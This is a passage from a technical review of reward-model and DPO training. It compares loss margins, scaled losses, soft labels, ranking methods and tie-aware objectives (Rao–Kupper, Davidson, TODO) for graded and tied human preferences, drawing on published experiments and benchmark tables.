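A small calculation suggests why the scores split. Suppose 55% of raters find A significantly better than B and 45% find B significantly better than A. The plain loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 0.20. With a margin of 3 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.55. If the raters split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.29 with the margin and 0.85 without it. Once a modest majority favours one side, the gap jumps to about the size of the margin. The scores then no longer give the chance that a rater prefers a response,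 because 70% of raters prefer A but a gap of 3.29 would mean 96% under the Bradley–Terry model.

This problem affects contested pairs most, because their raters disagree and give strong grades. A weight does not cause this problem. If both groups of raters choose the same grade, the weight multiplies both sides of the loss equally, so the gap at a 55 to 45 split stays at 0.20.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. According to Lambert, the team saw smaller improvements from it as training scaled up. A likely reason is that a reward model with more data can learn the strength of preferences without a margin, because opposing labels on similar pairs keep the gap between the two responses' scores small. A margin is also less useful when only the top two grades of preference remain, as in Llama 3's training data.

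### Margins estimated from the data

A developer can also set the margin without asking raters for a grade. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates a preference strength for each pair in the training data and uses it as an adaptive margin. The margin is larger for clearly different responses and smaller for similar ones.

On the pairs with the strongest preferences, an adaptive margin alone brought only minor gains, which the paper attributes to the already large differences within these pairs. The model also overfitted these pairs, with training loss falling faster than on the rest of the data while validation loss rose. Soft labels slowed the overfitting, and combining them with the adaptive margin worked particularly well. The two complement each other because the margin roughly sets how far apart the scores should be, and the soft label stops them from moving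 further apart. A pair with margin m and soft label μ in the same loss has its lowest loss when its scores differ by m + ln(μ / (1 − μ)), which is 4.2 for m = 2 and μ = 0.9.

Adding a margin to all the data also improved the reward model. This differs from Llama 2's results for near-ties, perhaps because an estimated preference strength can be close to 0 for any pair of similar responses, even if a rater graded the preference too strongly. But the estimate comes from the same labels that the model trains on, so a pattern that misleads the model may also inflate the margin.

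*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise adjusts the margin to the model's confidence in its rewards, which is cheaper than collecting human grades. The paper concludes that the best margin separates good responses from bad ones without overly penalizing subtle differences in quality.

### Weighted losses in HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3

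In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these losses. They trained reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each of the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the better response higher. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories.

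| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Loss margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

Chat-Hard is the category closest to near-ties, because it pairs a good response with a great one. Compared with the plain loss, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher on Chat-Hard and the margin loss scored 1.8 points lower, which is consistent with Llama 2's result. On Reasoning, where one answer is right and the other wrong, the plain loss was best.

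One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the scaled loss's advantage is that the margin loss can be high even when the model ranks a pair correctly, which they worry could lead the model away from a correct prediction. When raters graded a pair "much better" and the model ranks it correctly with a gap of only 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. However, the gradient on that pair still widens the gap under both losses, and its size is similar, at −0.881 for the margin loss and −0.807 for the scaled loss. The losses differ more on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong or already ranks correctly by a wide gap. If the model scores the winner 3 points below the loser, the gradient's magnitude is about 1 under the margin loss, which is its maximum for any pair, and about 2.9 under the scaled loss. At a correct gap of 3, the magnitude is about 0.5 under the margin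 loss and close to zero under the scaled loss.

Their other reason is that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, or near-ties, than on strong ones, so a loss that gives slight preferences less weight should be less sensitive to errors. The Llama 2 accuracies by grade support the premise.

The weights also have some basis in the statistical models for graded labels. Under the adjacent-category model that Agresti fitted to the typewriter-ribbon data, the odds that a label of grade k favours the better item are e^(kΔ), where Δ is the log odds for the mildest grade. The loss for the direction of such a label is −log σ(kΔ), and its gradient at a gap of 0 is −k/2, the same as for a scaled loss with weight k. For near-ties, weights of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore correct if the grades are evenly spaced. At wider gaps the gradient of the scaled loss is too steep. For a "much better" pair at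 a gap of 1, it is −0.807, compared with −0.142 under the statistical model. Agresti's estimates of the spacing would imply flatter weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.6.

The scaled loss's gain of 1.2 points from a few thousand training pairs is promising, but the true size of its advantage is uncertain. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and tested several checkpoints, then reported the highest RewardBench score. This raises all the reported scores and makes the differences between them noisier. The plain loss also did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so a wider search might have improved its score.

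Ratings regression did about as well as the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. A model trained to predict all five of HelpSteer2's ratings scored 92.4, slightly less than the one trained on helpfulness alone. Regression scores are easier to interpret because they mostly stay between 0 and 4. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse.

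The two kinds of training worked best in sequence, with regression first. Starting from the helpfulness regression model, the scaled loss raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, while the margin loss left it at 93.0 and the plain loss lowered it to 92.7. The reverse order, regression after the scaled loss, scored 92.2. Moving the best model's weights further in the direction training had taken them raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. At least for the scaled loss, grades from raters' direct comparisons worked better than grades calculated from differences between ratings, which averaged 92.9 across the four categories.

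The gain is barely visible in language models trained with the same losses. Wang and colleagues turned the three Bradley–Terry losses into versions of DPO and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with loss margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
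| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

HelpSteer2-Preference ranks scaled DPO first, but the three versions of DPO are within one standard error of each other on AlpacaEval, and their differences on Arena Hard are far smaller than the confidence intervals of about ±2.7 points. All three also scored below the starting model on Arena Hard. Reinforcement learning with the paper's best reward model gave much larger gains, up to 85.0 on Arena Hard. But that reward model combined the scaled loss with ratings regression and an extra step along the direction of training, so the 85.0 alone doesn't show how much the preference grades contributed.

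For HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, Wang and colleagues used the scaled loss for all their conventional reward models, citing the 2024 comparison as their reason. This time they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. The generative approach failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and worked only with a model that reasons before it answers.

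### "Slightly better" as a 75% preference

Soft labels need a number for each grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The training target would then be 0.75 by definition, and a tie would mean an even split.

Their theory depends on one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. Any single rater may be wrong, but the average label for a pair must equal the share of people who prefer the first response. They illustrate it with a competition in England to guess an ox's weight, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Forced-choice labels of 0 and 1 need the same assumption.

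If the assumption holds, finer grades reduce noise without changing what the model learns on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A forced-choice label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A rater who can also call a tie might answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same average but a variance of only 0.06. The difference is greatest for an evenly matched pair, where a forced choice has a variance of 0.25 and a tie label can have none. The gradient is σ(Δ) minus the label, so less noisy labels make training less noisy. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reward models and for DPO.

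To test it, the researchers took a public dataset of preference pairs and used a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, in place of raters. For each pair, the model gave the probability that one response was better. The researchers used that probability directly as the label or converted it to a label with two, three or five levels. They trained two small language models, with one and two billion parameters, as reward models and averaged five runs for each setting. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which was not part of the training data.

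| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with a tie) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit of grades in this test came from allowing a tie, which gained about 3.5 points over two-level labels for both models, while adding "slightly better" gained at most one more. However, the labels met the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption by construction, and the two-level labels were random draws from the model's probabilities. On pairs from the same source as the training data, the gains were at most half a point.

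They also varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 training pairs. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Share of tied pairs | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
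| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

With only ties, the model learns nothing, because giving every response the same score fits the labels perfectly. When up to 75% of the training pairs were ties, they raised held-out accuracy by one or two points at most and made no consistent difference on RewardBench. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that including some ties improves training, and that dropping them would do worse still because it leaves fewer pairs. The second claim is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because the table has no run on only the pairs with a winner, of which there were 8,192 at 75% ties.

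Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. The researchers measured each model's log loss against the stand-in rater's probabilities. A model that gave every pair an even chance would score 0.693. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than that baseline, even though they ranked more than 92% of the held-out pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Training on named winners always pushes the gap wider, and the ties counteracted this. The size of the gaps matters more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use it.

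Liu, Pan and colleagues prefer soft labels to the Rao–Kupper model because soft labels have no tie parameter to tune, and because the model would need more parameters to handle five grades. But someone still has to choose the soft-label values. For slight preferences, they suggest 0.25 and 0.75 in their guidelines and used 0.2 and 0.8 in their experiments. A statistical model can at least estimate its thresholds from the preference data.

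The harder problem is that a widely shared preference may not be a strong one. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a typo. Nearly everyone would prefer the clean one, but only slightly. A rater who follows the 75% definition should call it "better", and one who goes by the size of the difference should call it "slightly better". With the second label, the gap stops at 1.10, which may be what a developer wants, since a typo shouldn't be penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. But the gap no longer measures how many people would prefer the clean version.

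*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each response's single score with a probability distribution. The probability of preferring one response to another is then the probability that its score is higher. Under specific assumptions about the distributions, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In principle, a distribution can represent disagreement among raters separately from a small difference in quality, as the model of Zhang and colleagues does.

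### Using only the order of strengths

Margins, weights and soft labels all need a number for each grade. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only the order of the grades. If a rater graded one pair "clearly better" and another "slightly better", the first pair should have the larger gap, but the method doesn't specify how much larger.

The method sorts the pairs in a group from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. It then fits the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from choosing between two items to ranking several. Here the items are the pairs, and the score of each is its reward gap. For one strong pair with gap Δs and one slight pair with gap Δw, the probability of the correct order is

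e^Δs / (e^Δs + e^Δw + 1) × e^Δw / (e^Δw + 1).

The second factor is the plain Bradley–Terry probability for the slight pair, and for a group with a single pair the loss reduces to the plain Bradley–Terry loss. If both gaps are 1, the gradient with respect to the gap is −0.578 for the strong pair and +0.153 for the slight pair, so the optimizer widens the strong pair's gap and narrows the slight pair's. If the strong pair's gap is already 3, the gradients are about −0.156 and −0.155, so both gaps widen. The slight pair's gap therefore has no fixed target, but it can grow freely only while it stays well below the strong pair's.

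Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref with 30 random splits of the data. For training, they drew one of the four labels on each pair and discarded ties, which made up 26% of the labels. They tried three signals of preference strength.

| Signal of strength | Result compared with plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Rater's own grade, "slight" or "clear" | +0.6 points on RewardBench 2, not statistically significant (p = 0.414) |
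| Agreement among the four raters | +3.0 points on RewardBench 2 |
| Time the rater took | Poor performance |

Agreement among raters helped much more than their grades did. Ranking by agreement also matched the plain loss on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needs four labels for every pair, while the plain loss in this comparison learned from one, so a developer who pays for each label would save nothing.

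The researchers suggest that the result with raters' own grades was weak because self-reported strength is noisy and because the method can only rank pairs with different grades against each other. With two grades, a ranking holds at most one clear and one slight preference, so many pairs have no partner when one grade is much more common than the other. The researchers also suggest that tied pairs, which they left out, could be used to indicate a small difference.

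In a control that ranked pairs in random order, the model still beat one trained with the plain loss on held-out MultiPref pairs, but not on RewardBench 2. Some of the method's benefit on familiar data therefore comes from restraining the model, whether or not the strengths are meaningful.

### When raters use the grades differently

The main objection to using grades is that raters don't mean the same thing by them. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", yet the scaled loss counts the first rater's label three times as much. If that rater also tends to prefer longer answers, that preference gets triple weight too. A margin of 3 has a similar effect, since it widens the gaps on pairs judged by someone who uses strong words. The plain loss avoids the problem by ignoring the grades.

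The objection has some support, since raters agreed only moderately on the raw HelpSteer2-Preference grades. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest answers, which reduces the effect of any one rater's habits. The averaged preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings, but the same raters supplied both, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

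Kaufmann and colleagues addressed raters' different grading habits by ranking each rater's slight and clear preferences only against that rater's other answers. If those habits had been the main problem, this should have made the grades useful, but the gain was still small. Either individual raters use the grades inconsistently, or two grades are too few for a ranking method, and the experiment can't show which. HelpSteer2-Preference had three grades and averaged over several raters, which may be why its grades helped more.

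Another solution is to fit Agresti's cumulative model with separate cut points for each rater. MultiPref has about 42,000 labels from 227 raters, or about 184 each, which should be enough to roughly estimate the two cut points that separate ties, slight preferences and clear preferences. This method requires knowing who gave each label, which many public releases don't record.

Differences between rating companies are harder to correct. The scaled loss gives a typical multilingual pair in HelpSteer3-Preference about half the weight of a pair in English or code, because the multilingual labels cluster nearer 0. If this clustering comes from how the companies trained their raters, the reward model learns less from those pairs for reasons unrelated to the responses.

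## Training on tied pairs with a tie-aware objective

Most losses that use grades are still based on the Bradley–Terry model, which does not assign a probability to ties. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models do, and either can replace Bradley–Terry in the training loss. The loss on a pair is still the negative log-probability of the recorded label, but the label can now be "tie".

### What a win and a tie do to the reward gap

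Under Rao and Kupper's model, with threshold α = ln ν, the gradients of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ are

win: −σ(α − Δ)

tie: σ(Δ + α) − σ(α − Δ).

The gradient for a win is always negative, so the optimizer always widens the gap. The gradient for a tie has the same sign as the gap and is 0 at a gap of 0, so the optimizer narrows the gap whichever response is ahead. For Davidson's model with ν = 1, the gradients simplify to

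win: −σ(−Δ/2)

tie: σ(Δ/2) − ½.

Chen and colleagues built the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models into DPO, calling the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. They set ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper, so α is ln 3, or 1.10. At a gap of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is −σ(0.10) = −0.525 for a win and σ(2.10) − σ(0.10) = 0.891 − 0.525 = +0.366 for a tie. Under Davidson's model, it is −0.378 for a win and +0.122 for a tie.

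| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry: win | Soft label of 0.5 | Rao–Kupper: win | Tie | Davidson: win | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.750 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.269 | +0.231 | −0.525 | +0.366 | −0.378 | +0.122 |
| 3 | −0.047 | +0.453 | −0.130 | +0.854 | −0.182 | +0.318 |

DPO starts with every gap at 0, where a tie label has no effect. Once training on other pairs has moved the gap, the tie label pulls it back toward 0. At a gap of 3, one tie under Rao–Kupper pulls the gap down more strongly than six wins push it up.

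The protection covers only near-ties that are labelled as ties. The Rao–Kupper loss for a win is the plain loss with a margin of α, and Chen and colleagues note that DPO-RK without ties is the same as an earlier variant of DPO with a fixed offset. On forced-choice data, where raters must name a winner even between equal responses, DPO-RK therefore pushes near-ties apart harder than plain DPO does, with a gradient of −0.75 at the start of training compared with −0.5.

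With ν = 1, Davidson's loss is twice the soft-label loss at half the gap. The gap in DPO is proportional to β, so DPO-D is almost the same as plain DPO with half the β and a soft label of 0.5 for ties. The doubling should make little difference because Chen and colleagues trained with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

In DPO, a gap of 0 means that the odds between the two responses are the same as in the reference model, not that the responses are equally probable. If the reference model writes "red" three times as often as "green", a DPO model that fits a tie between them perfectly will too. According to Chen and colleagues' general formula, if a share γ of people prefer A to B, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β), which is 1 when γ is one half. They derive a similar formula for Davidson's model, with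 the ratio of the two win probabilities in place of γ / (1 − γ). Tied pairs should therefore keep the trained model close to the reference model.

### Tied pairs made from automatic scores

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with labelled ties existed, so they made their own. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual language model, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. From each set they took a clear pair, made up of the translations with the highest and lowest scores, and a tied pair, made up of the two non-identical translations with the closest scores. When the loss needed a winner for a tied pair, they used the translation with the higher score. This gave about 16,000 pairs for Chinese-to-English, and the same method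 gave about 800 for French-to-English.

The TL;DR summarization dataset contains human comparisons but no scores. The researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on all the pairs with plain DPO, then used that model's reward gaps to find the closest pair for each prompt. They labelled about 14,000 pairs, or 15.3%, as ties.

These ties are unusually close in BLEURT score because each is chosen from the 496 possible pairs of 32 translations. The clear pair has the largest score difference of any of these pairs. The data leave out pairs with intermediate differences, including pairs like those that Meta's raters called "slightly better". Equal scores also don't guarantee equal quality. One translation may get a name wrong and the other a verb, and a reader may care much more about one of these mistakes.

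### What the ties did to translation and summarization

For each method, the researchers trained models with a range of β values and recorded each model's output quality and KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is 0 when two models give every response the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The researchers measured translation quality with BLEURT, and summary quality by the share of 256 test prompts on which PairRM, a small reward model, preferred the trained model's summary to a human's. PairRM's win rates were up to five points higher than GPT-4's, but the two ranked the models similarly.

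The table gives the best score for each method, with the lowest divergence at which the method reached it in brackets.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| Plain DPO, ties added with a winner | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
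| DPO-RK, ties added as ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| DPO-D, ties added as ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

The table leaves out one run, plain DPO on clear Chinese–English pairs with β at 0.1. It had the highest BLEURT score of all, 67.7, because it wrote repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones. On COMET, another automatic metric, it scored 70.2, compared with 77.9 for the reference model.

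Adding ties to plain DPO lowered the best score on all three tasks, though by only 0.1 points in French–English. In Chinese–English it cut half a point from a gain of 5.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that this result is consistent with the common practice of discarding ties, which they trace to the developers of Llama 3 and of Alibaba's open model Qwen2. The tie-aware variants recovered the half point and ended up much closer to the reference model.

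DPO-D is nearly identical to plain DPO at half the β, which allows a sharper comparison than the researchers' own. If plain DPO runs at some β and DPO-D at twice that value, on the same pairs, almost the only difference is whether the tied pairs have an arbitrary winner or a tie label. The Chinese–English runs include five such matches.

| β, plain DPO | β, DPO-D | BLEURT, plain DPO | BLEURT, DPO-D | Divergence, plain DPO | Divergence, DPO-D |
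|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 51.3 | 42.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 36.4 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 15.5 | 10.1 |

The tie label was better in all five matches, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. It also scored higher in all five on COMET, which was not used to build the pairs, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. In the three summarization matches, the tie label led by 8.6, 8.2 and 1.1 points.

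A likely reason is that an arbitrary winner gives the same gradient on average as a soft label, but with more noise. In a check that supports this, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of the summarization data and retrained plain DPO with β at 0.3. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the original ones, a difference of six summaries out of 256, so the direction of those labels carried no detectable information.

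The case against dropping ties is weaker than the case against giving them a winner. Chen and colleagues argue that, at any given divergence, the tie-aware variants perform better than plain DPO trained on clear pairs. In Chinese–English, however, they tried no β above 1.55 for plain DPO. At that setting the score was still at its best and the divergence, at 29.0, was still falling. A higher β might have reached the same score at a divergence of 12, but they did not test one. In French–English, where the plain runs do reach low divergences, the advantage disappears. Plain DPO scored 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7, and DPO-D scored 76.6 at 10.3, though DPO-D's COMET score was slightly lower.

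DPO-RK also had trouble in French–English. With β at 1.2, its translations were 57% longer than the human ones, and their COMET score was 84.8, below the untrained model's 85.4. Chen and colleagues describe a large divergence from the reference model as a good indicator of this kind of failure, but the divergence in this run was only 11.8. With 800 training pairs, the French–English results may be weak evidence about either method.

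The summarization results are the best evidence that training on ties helps. Near a divergence of 6, plain DPO on clear pairs won 59.0% of comparisons and DPO-RK won 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so this difference alone could be chance, but the tie-aware variants also led at most nearby settings. Every experiment used a single random seed. The divergences also vary erratically between neighbouring values of β, which suggests that repeating a run could give a noticeably different result.

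### Whether the trained model recognises a tie

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell tied pairs from clear ones. They built 3,980 pairs of each kind from another set of Chinese sentences and computed each model's reward gap for every pair. A tie model converts the gap into probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, and the most probable outcome was taken as the prediction. With ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie when the gap is between −0.85 and 0.85. Davidson's rule with ν = 1 predicts one between −1.39 and 1.39.

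The table shows how often each answer was right for models trained with β = 0.1. A model that always answered "tie" would score 0% on clear pairs and 100% on tied ones.

| Training | Rao–Kupper rule, clear pairs | Rao–Kupper rule, tied pairs | Davidson rule, clear pairs | Davidson rule, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| Plain DPO, ties added with a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
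| Tie-aware variant for that rule | 74.5% | 71.7% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Plain DPO trained on clear pairs predicted a winner for most tied pairs. Its score gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2, larger than the average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. Rescaling the gaps would not fix this, because they are spread as widely on tied pairs as on clear ones. With DPO-RK, the gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 1.3, and those on clear pairs averaged 2.9. *Reward Lightning* reports the same problem in models that score video, so it does not seem to be specific to text.

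Adding tied pairs to plain DPO training, with an arbitrary winner for each, raised accuracy on tied pairs under the Rao–Kupper rule from 33.1% to 62.1%, even though the model never saw a tie label. Conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the score gaps small. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* uses this effect deliberately, adding ties labelled at random or in both directions and leaving the loss unchanged.

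DPO-RK's overall accuracy fell as β rose, from 73.1% with β at 0.1 to 58.5% with β at 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty for leaving the reference model makes it harder to learn to rank responses. This explanation fits the tied pairs better than the clear ones. Accuracy on tied pairs fell from 71.7% to 43.5%, but on clear pairs it only fell from 74.5% to 73.4%. With β at 1, DPO-RK could still rank responses, but it was much worse at recognising ties with a fixed cut-off. DPO-RK translated best with β between 0.3 and 0.5, so the 73.1% overstates its accuracy at those settings. Its overall accuracy with β at 0.5 was 64.2%.

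Another problem is that BLEURT scores determined the ties both in training and in this test. The test therefore measures how well a model has learned which translations BLEURT scores alike, and only indirectly how well it recognises equal quality.

### Ties between correct answers in mathematics

In the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues also report gains over plain DPO in mathematics and in a second translation experiment. The mathematics experiment used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers. When all eight sampled answers to a problem were correct, they picked two at random and called them a tie. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 70.9% of the test problems. After one pass through the training data at each of several β values, the tie-aware variants did better than plain DPO. They attribute this to the variants more often preserving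 answers that were already correct.

The explanation is plausible. Problems that the model always solves never produce a pair with one right and one wrong answer, so training on clear pairs alone uses only problems it sometimes fails. Nothing then keeps the model from drifting on the problems it always solves. Tied pairs bring those problems back into training and keep the model close to its original behavior on them.

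The theory doesn't quite guarantee this, because a tie fixes only the odds between the two responses in the pair. Two correct solutions could both become less likely, and a wrong one more likely, while the odds between the correct two stayed the same. In practice, a training step that preserves the odds between two long solutions probably preserves much of the model's other behaviour too. A useful control would be to train directly on some of the correct solutions, which is the usual way to preserve what a model already does well.

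The mathematical ties have the firmest basis of any in these experiments, since a program can check that both final answers are right. But a person might still strongly prefer the solution with clearer steps, and training on the tie label would teach the model to ignore that preference.

The second translation experiment used the ALMA-R-Preference dataset and counted two translations as tied if different metrics ranked them in different orders. The tie-aware variants beat plain DPO on every reported metric. These pairs are closer to contested pairs than to equal ones, since one metric may reflect a real improvement in fluency, for instance, and another a real loss in accuracy. If a developer wants a compromise between the metrics, a gap near 0 is a reasonable target, as Zhang and colleagues argued for contested human preferences. The results table shows each method's best result from five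 values of β. The comparison is fair because every method was tried with five values, but all the figures are somewhat optimistic if the best β was chosen on the same test set.

### TODO's ternary preferences

Guo and colleagues developed Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO) at about the same time, because plain DPO keeps widening the gap between equally good responses. TODO has three possible labels (better, worse and tied) and a threshold like Rao and Kupper's. It doesn't update the model on a tied pair with a gap of 0, which is why the tie column of the first table has a zero.

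Guo and colleagues took their ties from GPT-4's existing scores, so they needed no new annotation. They trained the open models Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B and reported that TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, both on test pairs from the same source as the training data and on RewardBench. They also compared the trained models on MT-Bench.

RewardBench contains no ties, so accuracy on it can't show whether the model learned to recognise them. It can show that training on ties did not harm the ranking of unequal responses, and perhaps improved it. In Chen and colleagues' classification test, DPO-RK identified far more ties than plain DPO trained on clear pairs, but picked the right winner less often (74.5% against 87.1%). The two findings are compatible, because a model that labels a clear pair a tie may still score the better response slightly higher, which is all that RewardBench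 requires.

The source of the labels also limits how well the result applies to human ties. Responses with equal scores may still differ in a direct comparison, as they did in HelpSteer2. TODO then pulls their rewards together, which removes a small but real difference.

### How rarely a judge may call a tie

Liu, Ge and Zhu, whose theorem describes the bias from ignoring ties, also trained on data with tie labels. They had two language models judge more than 160,000 preference pairs, with a tie as one possible answer. One judge marked 847 pairs as ties (at most 0.5%) and the other marked 3,553 (at most 2.2%).

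People who can mark a tie do so far more often than these two judges. Ties made up 20.4% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed and 26% of the labels in MultiPref. The two judges' tie rates also differ by a factor of four on the same pairs. Other judge prompts produce many more ties. With the prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested, the judge named no winner on more than half of the MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie. The number of ties in a judge-labelled dataset may depend more on the judge and its instructions than on the responses.

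Liu, Ge and Zhu report that the Rao–Kupper loss outperformed Bradley–Terry on this data. Ties can hardly be the main reason, because at least 97.8% of the pairs have a winner, and on those pairs the Rao–Kupper loss is Bradley–Terry with a loss margin of ln ν. Training a Rao–Kupper model on the wins alone would separate the effect of the margin from that of the tie labels. If it performs as well, the gain came from the margin, and the tie labels were unnecessary. Chen and colleagues' comparison also lacks this test for DPO-RK, though the matched runs of DPO-D and plain DPO partly make up for it.

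These tie rates also don't fit the tie parameters that researchers usually assume. A Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 would predict 42% ties if every pair had a true gap of 1, and 11% if every gap were 3. To produce 2.2% ties at a gap of 1, ν would have to be about 1.06, which makes the Rao–Kupper loss almost the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer who sets ν much higher is choosing a stronger loss margin for reasons unrelated to the judge's tie rate.

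### A tie parameter set by hand

Chen and colleagues assumed values for the tie parameters and didn't tune them. They say the values worked well but that tuning would probably improve the results. The choice affects how wins and ties balance in training. At a gap of 1 under Rao–Kupper, the gradients for a win and a tie are −0.424 and +0.421 with ν = 2, so they almost cancel. With ν = 5 they are −0.648 and +0.284, so a tie has less than half the influence of a win. A larger ν widens the tie threshold, which makes a tie more likely at a gap of 1, so the optimizer reduces the gap less.

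Estimating ν from their translation data would not have helped. The clear pairs are as different as possible and the tied pairs as similar as possible, so there are no intermediate pairs to show where the threshold lies. If the model could separate the two groups perfectly, raising ν and widening the gaps on clear pairs would keep improving the fit indefinitely. The threshold also describes how a judge perceives differences, and no judge compared these pairs.

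Human labels would supply such a threshold, but their ties would mix equal pairs with pairs that the rater couldn't judge. In Chen and colleagues' data, a tie always means a small difference on a known metric. The experiments therefore test the loss on clean tie labels, and human ones would probably be less informative.

MultiPref could be used to compare a tie-aware loss directly with soft labels, because its raters could call a tie and each pair has four labels. A developer could train two reward models on three of the four labels for each pair, one with soft labels of 0.5 for ties and the other with a tie-aware loss and an estimated ν. The developer could then use the fourth label to test whether the tie-aware model predicts preferences better, and whether it predicts ties on the pairs that people call ties.

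## Experiments that leave near-tied pairs out

A tie-aware loss needs tie labels, which most preference datasets lack. Developers who distrust near-tied pairs usually leave them out of training instead. They describe this rule far more often than they test it, and most tests concern DPO rather than reward models.

### What developers leave out

For Llama 3, Meta's raters compared responses from two different models and graded the winner "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team used only pairs from the top two grades, both for the reward model and for DPO. The paper's description of this rule includes no comparison with a model trained on every pair, so it does not show whether leaving out the closer pairs improved results.

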